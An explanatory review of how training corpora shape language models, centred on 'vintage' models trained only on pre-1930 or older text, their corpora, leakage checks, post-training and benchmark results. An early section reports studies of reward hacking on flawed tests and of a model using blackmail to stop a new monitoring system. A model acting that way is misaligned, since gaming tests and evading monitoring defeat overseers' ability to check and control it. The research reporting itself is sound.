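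Newer assistants may be getting more uniform. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news writing by journalists with text from two generations of models. The instruction-tuned models of 2025 wrote longer sentences but used a narrower range of words and grammatical constructions than either the older models or the journalists. Other things changed between the two generations, so this is weaker evidence about post-training than a comparison within one model family.

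Post-training therefore seems to override a model's manner more easily than its other traits. A developer could train a base model only on Victorian prose and still end up with a modern-sounding assistant if the post-training conversations come from a modern chatbot.

### Adding an association or breaking one

Between pretraining and the final stages of post-training, developers can train a model on synthetic documents in the hope of affecting what it learns next. In Anthropic's research on model spec midtraining, documents explaining the intended behaviour made later fine-tuning work better. Documents could also link two unrelated traits. After a model had trained on documents linking certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, training it to show one of these traits could bring out the other.

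In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to use documents to break the link between reward hacking and wider misalignment, which presumably exists because the corpus associates cheating with bad character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect test cases, which it could pass only by cheating.

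The documents made the wider misalignment worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs without them. In one scenario, where the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, the documents increased misalignment even before any reinforcement learning. Misalignment was still higher with the documents when the researchers left that scenario out.

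They then used the same reinforcement learning to test whether documents could add a new association. About 19,000 documents claimed that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents nor the reward hacking alone had much effect on the model's moral reasoning, but together they made it clearly more consequentialist.

Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add an association to a model but do not easily override one it learned in pretraining. This fits Ji and colleagues' emphasis on the amount of data, because the documents came to 200 million tokens and the pretraining corpus to trillions. But the comparison isn't clean, because the two sets of documents differed in subject and size, and the first also added a link between reward hacking and helpfulness. Jose and Stastny also trained only a small set of added parameters, on a model that had already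 been through post-training, and full training might have had a larger effect.

If they are right, removing text from a corpus could prevent a model from learning an association, while training on later documents could at most override it. It may also be easier to teach a historical model modern manners than to change a moral attitude that appears throughout its corpus.

### More reinforcement learning

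Most of these experiments used little or no reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues point out that some developers now use about as much computation for it as for pretraining, and they list as an open problem whether their persona would survive reinforcement learning.

OpenAI came closest to testing this, using the documents from Tice and colleagues' experiment. Its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about either aligned or misaligned AI, then gave it reasoning training on mathematics, programming and similar tasks. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide any effect of the documents.

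On the multiple-choice scenarios, the model trained on aligned documents still did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. The gap between the two models mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and on tasks with tools. Almost every conversational measure of alignment improved as reinforcement learning went on, and the reasoning training influenced these measures more than the documents did.

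This is good evidence that the effect of a small amount of text added late in training doesn't last, but weaker evidence about the effect of a whole corpus. If the model had seen at least 4 trillion tokens in pretraining, the documents made up less than 0.01% of its training text. The late safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment also had almost no effect at about that proportion. OpenAI's researchers say that the effect of text added earlier in training might last better.

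Other studies examine whether reinforcement learning creates new behaviour or only makes some existing behaviour more frequent. In one test, a model gets many attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) explains that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models with a few attempts, but the base models often catch up with many. This suggests that the base models could already produce the right solutions, but only rarely.

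*Echo Chamber* (2025) shows that the pretraining corpus can affect which format a model uses after reinforcement learning narrows its output. The researchers pretrained small models on mathematics solutions in two formats, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In one run, the model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the first format and 28% in the second, but reinforcement learning soon made it use the second almost exclusively. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model settled on the first instead.

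*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can do more than select among strategies a model already has. In a controlled task that could be solved through many small steps, reinforcement learning produced strategies that combined steps or carried them out in parallel, which the base model did not have in complete form. The model needed to have seen short chains of steps in pretraining. When the researchers included just as many steps but did not chain them together, the new strategies did not develop as they had before. So a restricted corpus might limit what reinforcement learning can build, even if the corpus doesn't have to contain the finished behaviour.

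All of this concerns problem-solving, and values may work differently. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that post-training has only a superficial effect. They don't show whether the training built these traits or strengthened a persona the models had already learned, but the practical result may be the same for a developer.

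Reinforcement learning can also change traits that it doesn't reward. Lu and colleagues trained two of their copies of the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding them for correct answers. Both learned to get about 59% right, but refusal of harmful requests fell by 17 points in the copy that had last trained on web text and by 6 in the copy that had last trained on safety text. A developer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the change.

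## How is a model built from historical text alone?

The experiments so far edited a modern corpus or added to it. A historical model is a more drastic experiment because its developers train it from scratch and try to exclude everything written after a chosen cutoff date. Owain Evans proposed the idea in a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, and people in the field often use his word "vintage" for them. He mainly wanted to test foresight. Researchers could see how well a model trained on text up to 2019 predicts the course of the pandemic, or whether one trained on text up to 1600 could work out Newton's laws. He also wanted to know what it would be like to talk to someone from 1700.

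Asking a modern model to play a Victorian is much easier than training one on historical text alone, but the modern model has to suppress what it has learned about the twentieth century. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) cites work by Underwood and colleagues arguing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes the anachronisms. As in the earlier two-speaker example, a prompt only changes the odds that the speaker is modern.

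### The models so far

Several of these models are hobby projects. Hayk Grigorian and Hamed Yaghoobian built TimeCapsuleLLM from London texts. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) gives the size of that corpus as about 90 GB. AI Beat's *The Model That Stopped at 1930* reports that Venturella's Mr. Chatterbox was trained on 28,000 Victorian texts held by the British Library. Michael Hla made GPT-1900, and a team of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoff dates.

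The best-documented models are more recent. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930. Outside English, Kocur trained three Polish models (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026), and Liu trained one on Classical Chinese.

| Model | Language and period | Parameters | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
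| TimeCapsuleLLM | London English, 1800–1875 | Up to 1.2 billion | About 90 GB |
| Mr. Chatterbox | Victorian English, 1837–1899 | 340 million | 28,000 texts |
| GPT-1900 | English, before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| talkie-1930 | English, to the end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
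| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, before 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |

The researchers chose their cutoff dates for reasons that have little to do with a model's character. Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. Luo and colleagues chose the last full year before the First World War, and Liu chose the conventional starting year of modern Chinese history.

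Levine and colleagues believe talkie is the largest historical model. In April 2026 they were training a GPT-3-level successor and hoped to release it that summer.

Training a small historical model is cheap, but preparing the corpus is difficult. Constantin trained a model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff for about $80, and Kocur trained all three Polish models on a single rented graphics card for about $104.

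### How much text is there?

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter. The model talkie matches this ratio, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens.

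TypewriterLM's corpus has 54 billion tokens, or only 7.5 per parameter. By the same rule, that is enough for a model of just 2.7 billion parameters. To compensate, Luo and colleagues trained on the corpus 2.59 times over, so the model processed about 140 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter.

| Model | Distinct tokens | Passes | Tokens processed | Processed per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 2.59 | 140 billion | 19 |
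| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 6.7 billion | 2 | 13.4 billion | 38 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.24 billion | 4.8 | 5.9 billion | 6 |

Training on a text a second time helps a model less than training on new text, because the model has already learned some of what is in it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass added less, and eventually more passes added nothing. TypewriterLM is well within the four-pass limit, and Lüshi-1840 is slightly past it.

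Kocur had saved each Polish model after its first pass and could therefore check this on historical text. Increasing the number of parameters improved predictions about twice as much as a second pass did. At the end of training, the smallest model predicted its training text slightly better than held-out text, by 0.025 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For the largest model the gap was 0.067. Kocur reads this as a sign that larger models memorise more of the text they train on twice.

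Modern corpora are much larger. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 21 times as many as talkie and 100 times as many as TypewriterLM's corpus contains. This is about 170 tokens for each of its 32 billion parameters. Developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. Evans suggested that a leading model might need 50 trillion words.

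No count of all digitised text from before 1900 seems to exist, so any figure is an estimate. Luo and colleagues took 52.7 billion tokens, nearly all of their corpus, from one collection of scanned books from Harvard's libraries. That collection has few newspapers and periodicals, which make up much of what people printed. Levine and colleagues think they could enlarge their corpus to well over a trillion tokens, but the larger corpus would run to 1930 and may include languages other than English. If between a third and a half of it is from before 1900, perhaps 400 billion tokens are available.

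Four passes over 400 billion tokens would provide 1.6 trillion training tokens, enough for a model of 80 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. So the quantity of text probably doesn't rule out a fairly capable pre-1900 model in English, though it does rule out one trained on anything like 50 trillion words. The prospects are much worse in other languages. In Polish, for example, Kocur downloaded all of the Internet Archive's roughly 358,000 items from the period.

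Some text libraries have digitised isn't available for training either. HathiTrust, a large library archive, requires an agreement before anyone can download its texts in bulk, so Kocur left it out. The Polish National Library's newspapers were also inaccessible when he collected the corpus.

Evans suggested creating more text by having a language model paraphrase and rearrange real documents from the period, which would vary the wording while keeping the content. A modern model might introduce modern ideas into its paraphrases, so he proposed training a weaker model on clean text from before 1900 and using it to generate extra text to train a better one. The weaker model's mistakes might also end up in the new corpus.

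The speakers in a historical corpus also depend on what libraries kept. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus is books from Harvard. In the Polish corpus, 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals, and about four fifths of the text comes from one library in Kraków. Two historical models with the same cutoff could therefore differ in character because one learned from scholarly books and the other from newspapers. Evans also points out that much practical engineering knowledge in 1800 was never written down.

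### Errors from scanning

Digital publishing didn't exist in 1930, so every book and newspaper in these English and Polish corpora was originally printed on paper. Libraries scanned the pages, and most then used optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. Older OCR software works well only on clean scans with simple layouts. Levine and colleagues show an example from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "Emerald City" comes out as "Emerald Cit4" and most of the surrounding lines are worse.

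Levine and colleagues tested how much transcription quality matters by training models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computation, ordinary OCR text gave only 30% of the performance of human-transcribed text, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the OCR text with simple pattern-matching rules raised this to about 70%. They call this measure "learning efficiency" but don't give a formula, so it isn't clear whether the 30% refers to test scores or to the computation needed to reach a given score. If it refers to computation, a developer using ordinary OCR text would need more than three times as much to reach the same score.

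Newer OCR systems use a language model that can also read images, and they make fewer mistakes. But Levine and colleagues found that these systems sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts, which defeats the purpose of training only on historical text. The team is now building its own OCR system for historical documents.

Kocur tried to correct twenty passages of about 400 characters from the Polish scans by hand. Eleven could be corrected, and in those only 0.68% of characters were wrong. The other nine were beyond repair because the software had interleaved two columns line by line or joined a sentence to a piece of the next article. The sample is so small that the true share of unusable passages might be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Still, an error like "Cit4" probably does less harm to a model than a sentence whose second half belongs to a different story, because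 the model learns by predicting what comes next.

Cleaning a corpus can remove useful text. Kocur sensibly filtered out garbage by dropping lines in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. Those lines made up 9.9% of the total but contained 52% of the digits in the text, because the rule also removed price lists and tables. So a historical model may be poor at arithmetic because cleaning removed numbers from its training data, not because people before 1918 wrote few of them down.

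Liu could skip OCR because others had already transcribed the Chinese classics. Their transcriptions had modern punctuation, and converting simplified characters back to traditional ones introduced errors, such as changing the word for "said" to the word for "cloud" about 14,000 times. Liu therefore says that the 1840 cutoff applies to the wording of the texts but not to their spelling or punctuation.

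### Keeping later text out

Information from after the cutoff can still get into the corpus, a problem called temporal leakage. A catalogue may give the wrong date, or it may give the right date for the work when the scanned copy is a later edition with a modern introduction or footnotes. Library stamps and the notices that scanning companies add to each file also introduce modern text. According to Luo and colleagues, TimeCapsuleLLM still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

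Serials are a less obvious problem. A catalogue may date a journal by the year it began, so a 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 can end up in the corpus. Luo and colleagues found this out after training, when TypewriterLM's answers showed knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both answers to later volumes of long-running serials.

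Liu had no reliable dates because the Chinese collections give only a title and at best a dynasty. For the first version of the corpus, Liu assigned each book to the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth century, because his surname is also the name of a dynasty. The corpus effectively stopped in 1644, two centuries too early, but also contained twentieth-century writing. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, its most likely continuation was the reign that began in 1851.

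For the second version, a modern language model estimated when each of 9,643 books was composed, using the book's title, category, length and first 160 characters. The model supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the corpus. Rules then removed books and paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, modern publishers or modern scholars.

After this clean-up, almost all of those markers were gone, but Liu points out that this only proves the rules ran. A search for markers the rules didn't use found at least four books probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The four books are only 0.05% of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the notes and prefaces.

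A list of forbidden words can also remove too much. Kocur searched the Polish corpus for modern terms and then read the matches. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press in 1914. A report on a loan made in 1908 mentioned 1968, when the last payment was due. An encyclopedia contained the year 1989 because the software had misread 1289. Kocur kept terms such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo" on the list, since they had no innocent uses, and required supporting evidence for ambiguous ones. One check used spelling, since later Polish print uses "-cja" where many periodicals of the time had "-cya".

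The audit and deduplication together removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5% of the text. Some later writing remained because the library that supplied it records the date of the original work rather than that of the translation. The corpus therefore contains eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus.

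Those amounts are small but, as with GPT-2's French, may be enough for a model to learn from. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find anachronistic documents by the short word sequences they contain, and removed the documents it flagged. Even so, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model also learned some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

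Filtering can't remove one kind of leakage, which Evans calls a "shadow of the future." What survives from the past depends on what later people cared about. If a library kept Darwin's books and threw out those of his forgotten critics, a model trained on its collection will probably give Darwin more weight than most readers did in 1860.

### Testing the cutoff

Developers need to test the model as well as the corpus. A common method is to measure the model's loss, or how poorly it predicts text, on descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and divided the loss on each description by its length in bytes. This measure, called bits per byte, can be compared across models that divide words into tokens differently. The historical models' loss started to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards,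 while the loss of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. Levine and colleagues did the same with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* and found that talkie's loss increased after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Descriptions of some events are harder to predict than others, regardless of a model's training data. Liu corrected for this by dividing the historical model's surprise, measured in bits, by that of a modern reference model on the same text. The test text was a set of imperial annals, compiled by historians between 1914 and 1927, that covers years before and after the cutoff. For events up to 1820, Lüshi-1840 needed 0.958 times as many bits as the reference, so it predicted them slightly better. For events after 1840, it needed 1.326 times as many. The second figure divided by the first is about 1.38, compared with 0.99 to 1.01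 for general-purpose modern models.

Liu then tested whether the corpus caused the rise by comparing models of 294 million parameters that differed only in their training text. The ratio was 1.33 for the model trained on the pre-1840 corpus and fell to 1.16 when Liu added later court records. This is good evidence that the ratio depends on what is in the corpus.

Lüshi-1840's surprise relative to the reference model rose gradually, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.31 for the 1850s, so it doesn't pick out a particular year. The two smaller models began to differ in the 1820s rather than in 1840 because the court chronicles in the pre-1840 corpus end in 1820, and historians didn't compile the next reign's until 1856. The same should be roughly true of any historical model, because people go on writing about an event for decades. A model with an 1899 cutoff will have been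 trained on much less text about 1895 than about 1850, so its knowledge may be somewhat older than the cutoff suggests.

A high surprise score also can't rule out a small leak, because the score is averaged over many events and would stay high even if the model had learned about a few later ones. None of Liu's tests of the model detected the late material that the search of the corpus had found.

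Recall tests check for individual leaks. Luo and colleagues asked several models whether they knew about each of 1,744 events and, if so, what happened and in what year. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. To meet the looser of two standards, a model had to give correct information that wasn't in the question, but it could get the year wrong.

| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
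|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger tuning set | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM can recall almost nothing even from its own period, so a leak might not show up in the right-hand column, where it looks the cleanest. Relative to what each model recalls from before its cutoff, talkie leaks less than TypewriterLM (1.7% against 3%). These percentages are based on only about nine events for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and some may be lucky guesses. When Luo and colleagues also required the right year, almost no events after the cutoff counted as recalled.

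The base version of talkie recalled only 8.8% of earlier events and 0.3% of later ones, so both figures rose a great deal with post-training. Post-training may only have taught the model to answer questions properly, but it used modern models, which could have passed on some of their knowledge. These tests also measure only factual knowledge. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have absorbed social values from after 1913, which would be much harder to notice than an out-of-period fact such as a president's name.

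### Post-training without a modern voice

Developers usually teach a base model to answer questions by training it on conversations from modern chatbots, but this would give a historical model a modern manner. The developers of talkie and TypewriterLM looked in old books for material to use instead.

Levine and colleagues started with old books whose structure resembles questions and answers, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They turned entries into pairs of requests and replies and fine-tuned talkie on them. This taught talkie to respond conversationally with period content, but it still followed instructions poorly.

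They then had talkie respond to a range of synthetic requests, such as summarising a document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and they used direct preference optimisation to make talkie more likely to give the kind it preferred. On test requests, the average rating Claude gave talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

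In the judging stage, talkie wrote all the answers itself, but the judge could still make its style more modern. If a judge rates answers with numbered points slightly higher, training makes such answers a little more common, and the effect builds up over many rounds. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie wrote in lists, like a modern web article.

Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, favours models trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text. He says talkie's base model qualifies, but the chat version doesn't quite. Mr. Chatterbox has the same problem, because its developer also used modern models to write practice conversations. Levine and colleagues accept that the judge made talkie more modern. They hope eventually to use a historical base model as the judge, once one is good enough to recognise a helpful answer.

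Luo and colleagues were stricter about the answers. Each one comes from a particular passage printed before 1914, and every word in it must belong to

V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in passage p and A is a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Numbers have to appear in the passage too. If a passage about soap mentions tallow and lye but never uses the word "chemical", no answer based on it can use that word either. A program checks every answer and discards those that break the rule, with some allowance for word endings and scanning errors.

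Luo and colleagues also started with the answers and generated questions to fit them. For the first 1,000 pairs, Claude Opus wrote the questions and people checked them for anachronisms. The researchers then trained their own base model to write a question for a given answer, which produced 287,860 more pairs after another language model removed the incoherent ones. For longer conversations, they used old dialogues and parliamentary debates, with the original speeches as the replies.

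Even the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, is built from the historical corpus. A tokenizer built from modern text would have given the model tokens for modern words.

All this seems to weaken the model only modestly. In paired comparisons on requests that a historical model could reasonably answer, the version of TypewriterLM tuned on the small set beat GPT-1900 46.5% of the time, although GPT-1900 was trained on answers that modern models wrote freely. But TypewriterLM is more than twice as large, which probably helped it. The judge, GPT-4o mini, may rate modern-sounding answers higher and so may have favoured GPT-1900.

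The rule controls which words appear, but not how they are arranged or which answers are kept. A modern model ranked the candidates for the first 1,000 examples, and a numbered list made entirely of words from 1880 would still pass. Even so, the rule is a much tighter restriction than talkie's, and it applies to every answer the model learns from.

Post-training can also remove part of what a model learned from its corpus. The model card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a version fine-tuned on 32,489 conversation pairs, chosen to exclude strong opinions, political positions and moral judgments inappropriate to the period. Hla wanted a model focused on science as a basis for physics experiments. For the same purpose he had given it extra training on physics texts from as late as 1904, so its cutoff for physics is later than 1900. If this version gives a bland reply about politics,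 the cause is more likely to be the filtering than the nineteenth-century texts.

Kocur and Liu did no post-training, so their models can only continue a passage. This makes them awkward to question, but no modern judge or conversation has influenced the models' output.

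## What can a historical model do?

Historical models score worse than modern ones on most tests of ability. Modern models typically also differ in size and amount of training, so the scores alone can't show how much the age of the text matters. To control for size and computation, Levine and colleagues built a modern twin of talkie with the same architecture and 13 billion parameters, and trained it with the same amount of computation on a web corpus called FineWeb. Because size and computation match, the twin must also have processed about as many tokens as talkie.

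Talkie did about as well as its twin on language understanding and numeracy, but clearly worse on knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the gap roughly halved.

Half of the gap therefore remained on questions that someone in 1930 could have answered. The age of the text may explain some of this, but the corpora also differ in other ways. Talkie learned from scans full of errors, while web pages were digital from the start. Talkie's corpus also contains only publications, such as books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions, whereas the web also has code and millions of casual conversations in which people explain things to each other. Someone in 1930 might have known how to get wax out of a tablecloth, but few publications explained it, whereas thousands of web pages do.

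Levine and colleagues suspect that the scans and the mix of subjects are responsible, but they haven't measured how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by training a third model on scans of modern books, transcribed with the same software. Its training text would resemble talkie's in scanning errors and most genres but differ in age. The answer matters to anyone considering a pre-1900 corpus, because better software can fix scanning errors but can't recover conversations that nobody wrote down.

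### Questions from the period

Most benchmarks test what people know today, which favours the twin. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, trial records and school textbooks. Each question comes with a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897, and the model has to answer as that source would.

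For open models, the researchers compared the probability of the real answer with those of several distractors that were either factually wrong or in the wrong style for the period. They counted the answer with the highest probability per token as the model's choice. The table shows the share of correct choices.

| Model | Filling in missing text | Short passages in a given voice | Knowledge and inference |
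|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Modern twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| talkie-1930, chat version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

Each question had between three and seven distractors, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least 12.5% of the time. Qwen did worse than that in the first two columns, probably because many of the distractors are in modern prose. These columns therefore partly measure how strongly a model favors old-fashioned writing. In the last column, which is better evidence of ability, talkie beat its twin by 10 points and beat Qwen by 6, although Qwen has more than five times as many parameters.

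However, talkie may have trained on some of the books the questions are based on. Underwood and colleagues started from the same collection of scanned Harvard books that Levine and colleagues drew on. Underwood's team found no sign that four modern models had memorised the texts, but they didn't check talkie.

The chat version's knowledge score is surprising, because post-training had greatly improved talkie's recall of historical events in Luo and colleagues' test. The tests' different methods may explain this. The recall test required the model to answer a question, which a base model does badly. *Chronologic* only measured the probability the model assigned to a prewritten answer, and post-training may have made period wording less probable even when the model could recall the fact.

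When the models had to write their own answers, the historical ones did clearly worse than the commercial ones. So talkie is better at recognising what someone in 1880 might have written than at producing it.

### Benchmarks in modern English

Luo and colleagues tested several historical models and two modern ones on standard benchmarks. ARC has an easy and a challenging set of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model reads a description of an everyday situation and picks the most plausible of four continuations. A model that guessed at random would score about 25% on each ARC set and on HellaSwag.

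| Model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
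| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Larger historical models generally did better. But talkie, with 13 billion parameters, only matched GPT-2 XL, a model one-eighth its size, on HellaSwag, and four of the five historical models scored close to chance on the harder science questions.

HellaSwag is supposed to test common sense, which people in 1913 also had, so Luo and colleagues checked whether the historical models were failing because of the questions' subjects or their wording. They first used keywords to remove questions that required knowledge or culture from after 1800, which left 5,362 of the original 10,042. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the remaining questions in older prose with a setting before 1800, which produced 2,048 questions. For example, someone baking cookies might instead be baking biscuits at the hearth.

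| Model | All questions | Modern subjects removed | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie-1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern subjects had little effect on Qwen's lead over TypewriterLM, but rewriting the questions reduced it from 30 points to 14. On the rewritten questions, talkie scored 11 points above GPT-2 XL and less than 2 below Qwen. The rewriting barely changed talkie's score, perhaps because its corpus is larger and runs to 1930, so it contains more prose close to today's.

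Claude may have accidentally made some questions harder, which would explain part of the modern models' decline but not why GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM improved. Claude's questions also only imitate old prose, and questions taken from real eighteenth-century texts might favour the historical models more.

A benchmark score thus depends partly on how familiar a model is with the benchmark's style. Researchers can usually ignore this when they compare modern models, which have all been trained on web text, but not when one of the models has never been trained on any. Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic questions from their comparison with the twin but didn't rewrite the rest in older English, so some of the remaining gap in knowledge may be due to wording.

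Wording is unlikely to explain every weakness. Luo and colleagues also gave the chat versions 263 prompts with requirements that a program can check. Under strict marking, talkie met 22.6% of the individual instructions and GPT-1900 met 15.4%, even though they had left out prompts unsuitable for a historical model.

### Learning to program from examples

A model trained only on old text also gives researchers an unusually clean test of learning. When a modern model solves a programming problem, the solution may have been in its training data. Talkie's corpus ends six decades before the first release of the programming language Python, so the model is very unlikely to have been trained on any Python, even though some later text leaked in.

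Levine and colleagues gave talkie, its twin and several smaller pairs of models problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt included a few other Python functions as examples. A model had 100 attempts at a problem and got credit if any of them worked. This is a generous rule. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of getting credit is

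1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts gets credit 63% of the time.

Even so, the historical models did far worse than the modern ones, whose corpus includes code. The historical models improved slowly but steadily with more training compute. Their correct solutions were all either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a function in the prompt.

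The most interesting success involved a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It turns each letter into a number from 0 to 25, adds 5, wraps around at the end of the alphabet and turns the result back into a letter:

```python
return "".join([chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")) for ch in s])
```

Talkie had to write the function that decodes the message. It produced this:

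```python
return "".join([chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a")) for ch in s])
```

The only difference is that the plus sign before the 5 has become a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, since talkie changed the one character that mattered and kept the other plus sign. But a model that copies its examples with occasional errors will sometimes get the right answer by chance, and talkie had 100 attempts. It would help to know how many attempts contained the correct change and how many contained useless ones. Another test could use functions whose inverses need a different kind of edit, such as reversing the order of two steps.

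These results show some ability to work with an unfamiliar notation, but they don't show that a historical model can learn to program, because none of its solutions required it to design a multi-step procedure.

### Rediscovering modern physics

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes this test. The corpus must not contain the theory, and the prompt may supply only earlier observations and consistency requirements. The model then has to invent principles similar to Einstein's. The paper mentions Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, as a recent attempt.

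Hla's attempt started from GPT-1900, his model with 3.3 billion parameters. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he continued pretraining on physics texts, fine-tuned the model on physics examples, and then used reinforcement learning on what he calls contradictions. These are experimental observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain.

One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Light below a certain frequency never does this, however bright it is, but nineteenth-century wave theory predicted that bright enough light of any colour eventually would. Other prompts concerned radioactive decay and the spectrum of light from hot objects (blackbody radiation). The model had to reason about why the physics in its training data failed to account for the evidence.

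Hla used a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE. In its basic form, an answer with reward r moves the parameters in the direction

r · ∇log p(answer | prompt)

Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation after 385 steps. The model card doesn't show what that means in terms of the physics, so the score could reflect a few good explanations or many partly relevant ones.

Deciding which puzzle requires a new theory is a large part of the discovery, and the prompts gave much of that away. They identified the observations that mattered and stated that the model's physics couldn't explain them. A physicist in 1900 had no such assurance, and could reasonably have expected someone to explain the photoelectric effect with existing physics.

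The rewards gave the model more help, because whoever designs a reward for good reasoning about the photoelectric effect already knows how physicists explained it. Suppose one answer in a thousand happens to suggest that light carries energy in fixed amounts. If the reward favours that answer, training will make it common, but the knowledge that it is right will have come from the reward. The experiments on mathematical reasoning showed that reinforcement learning can make rare answers frequent without the model learning anything new. To rule this out, Hla would have to train the model on contradictions from other fields and keep the quantum ones for the test.

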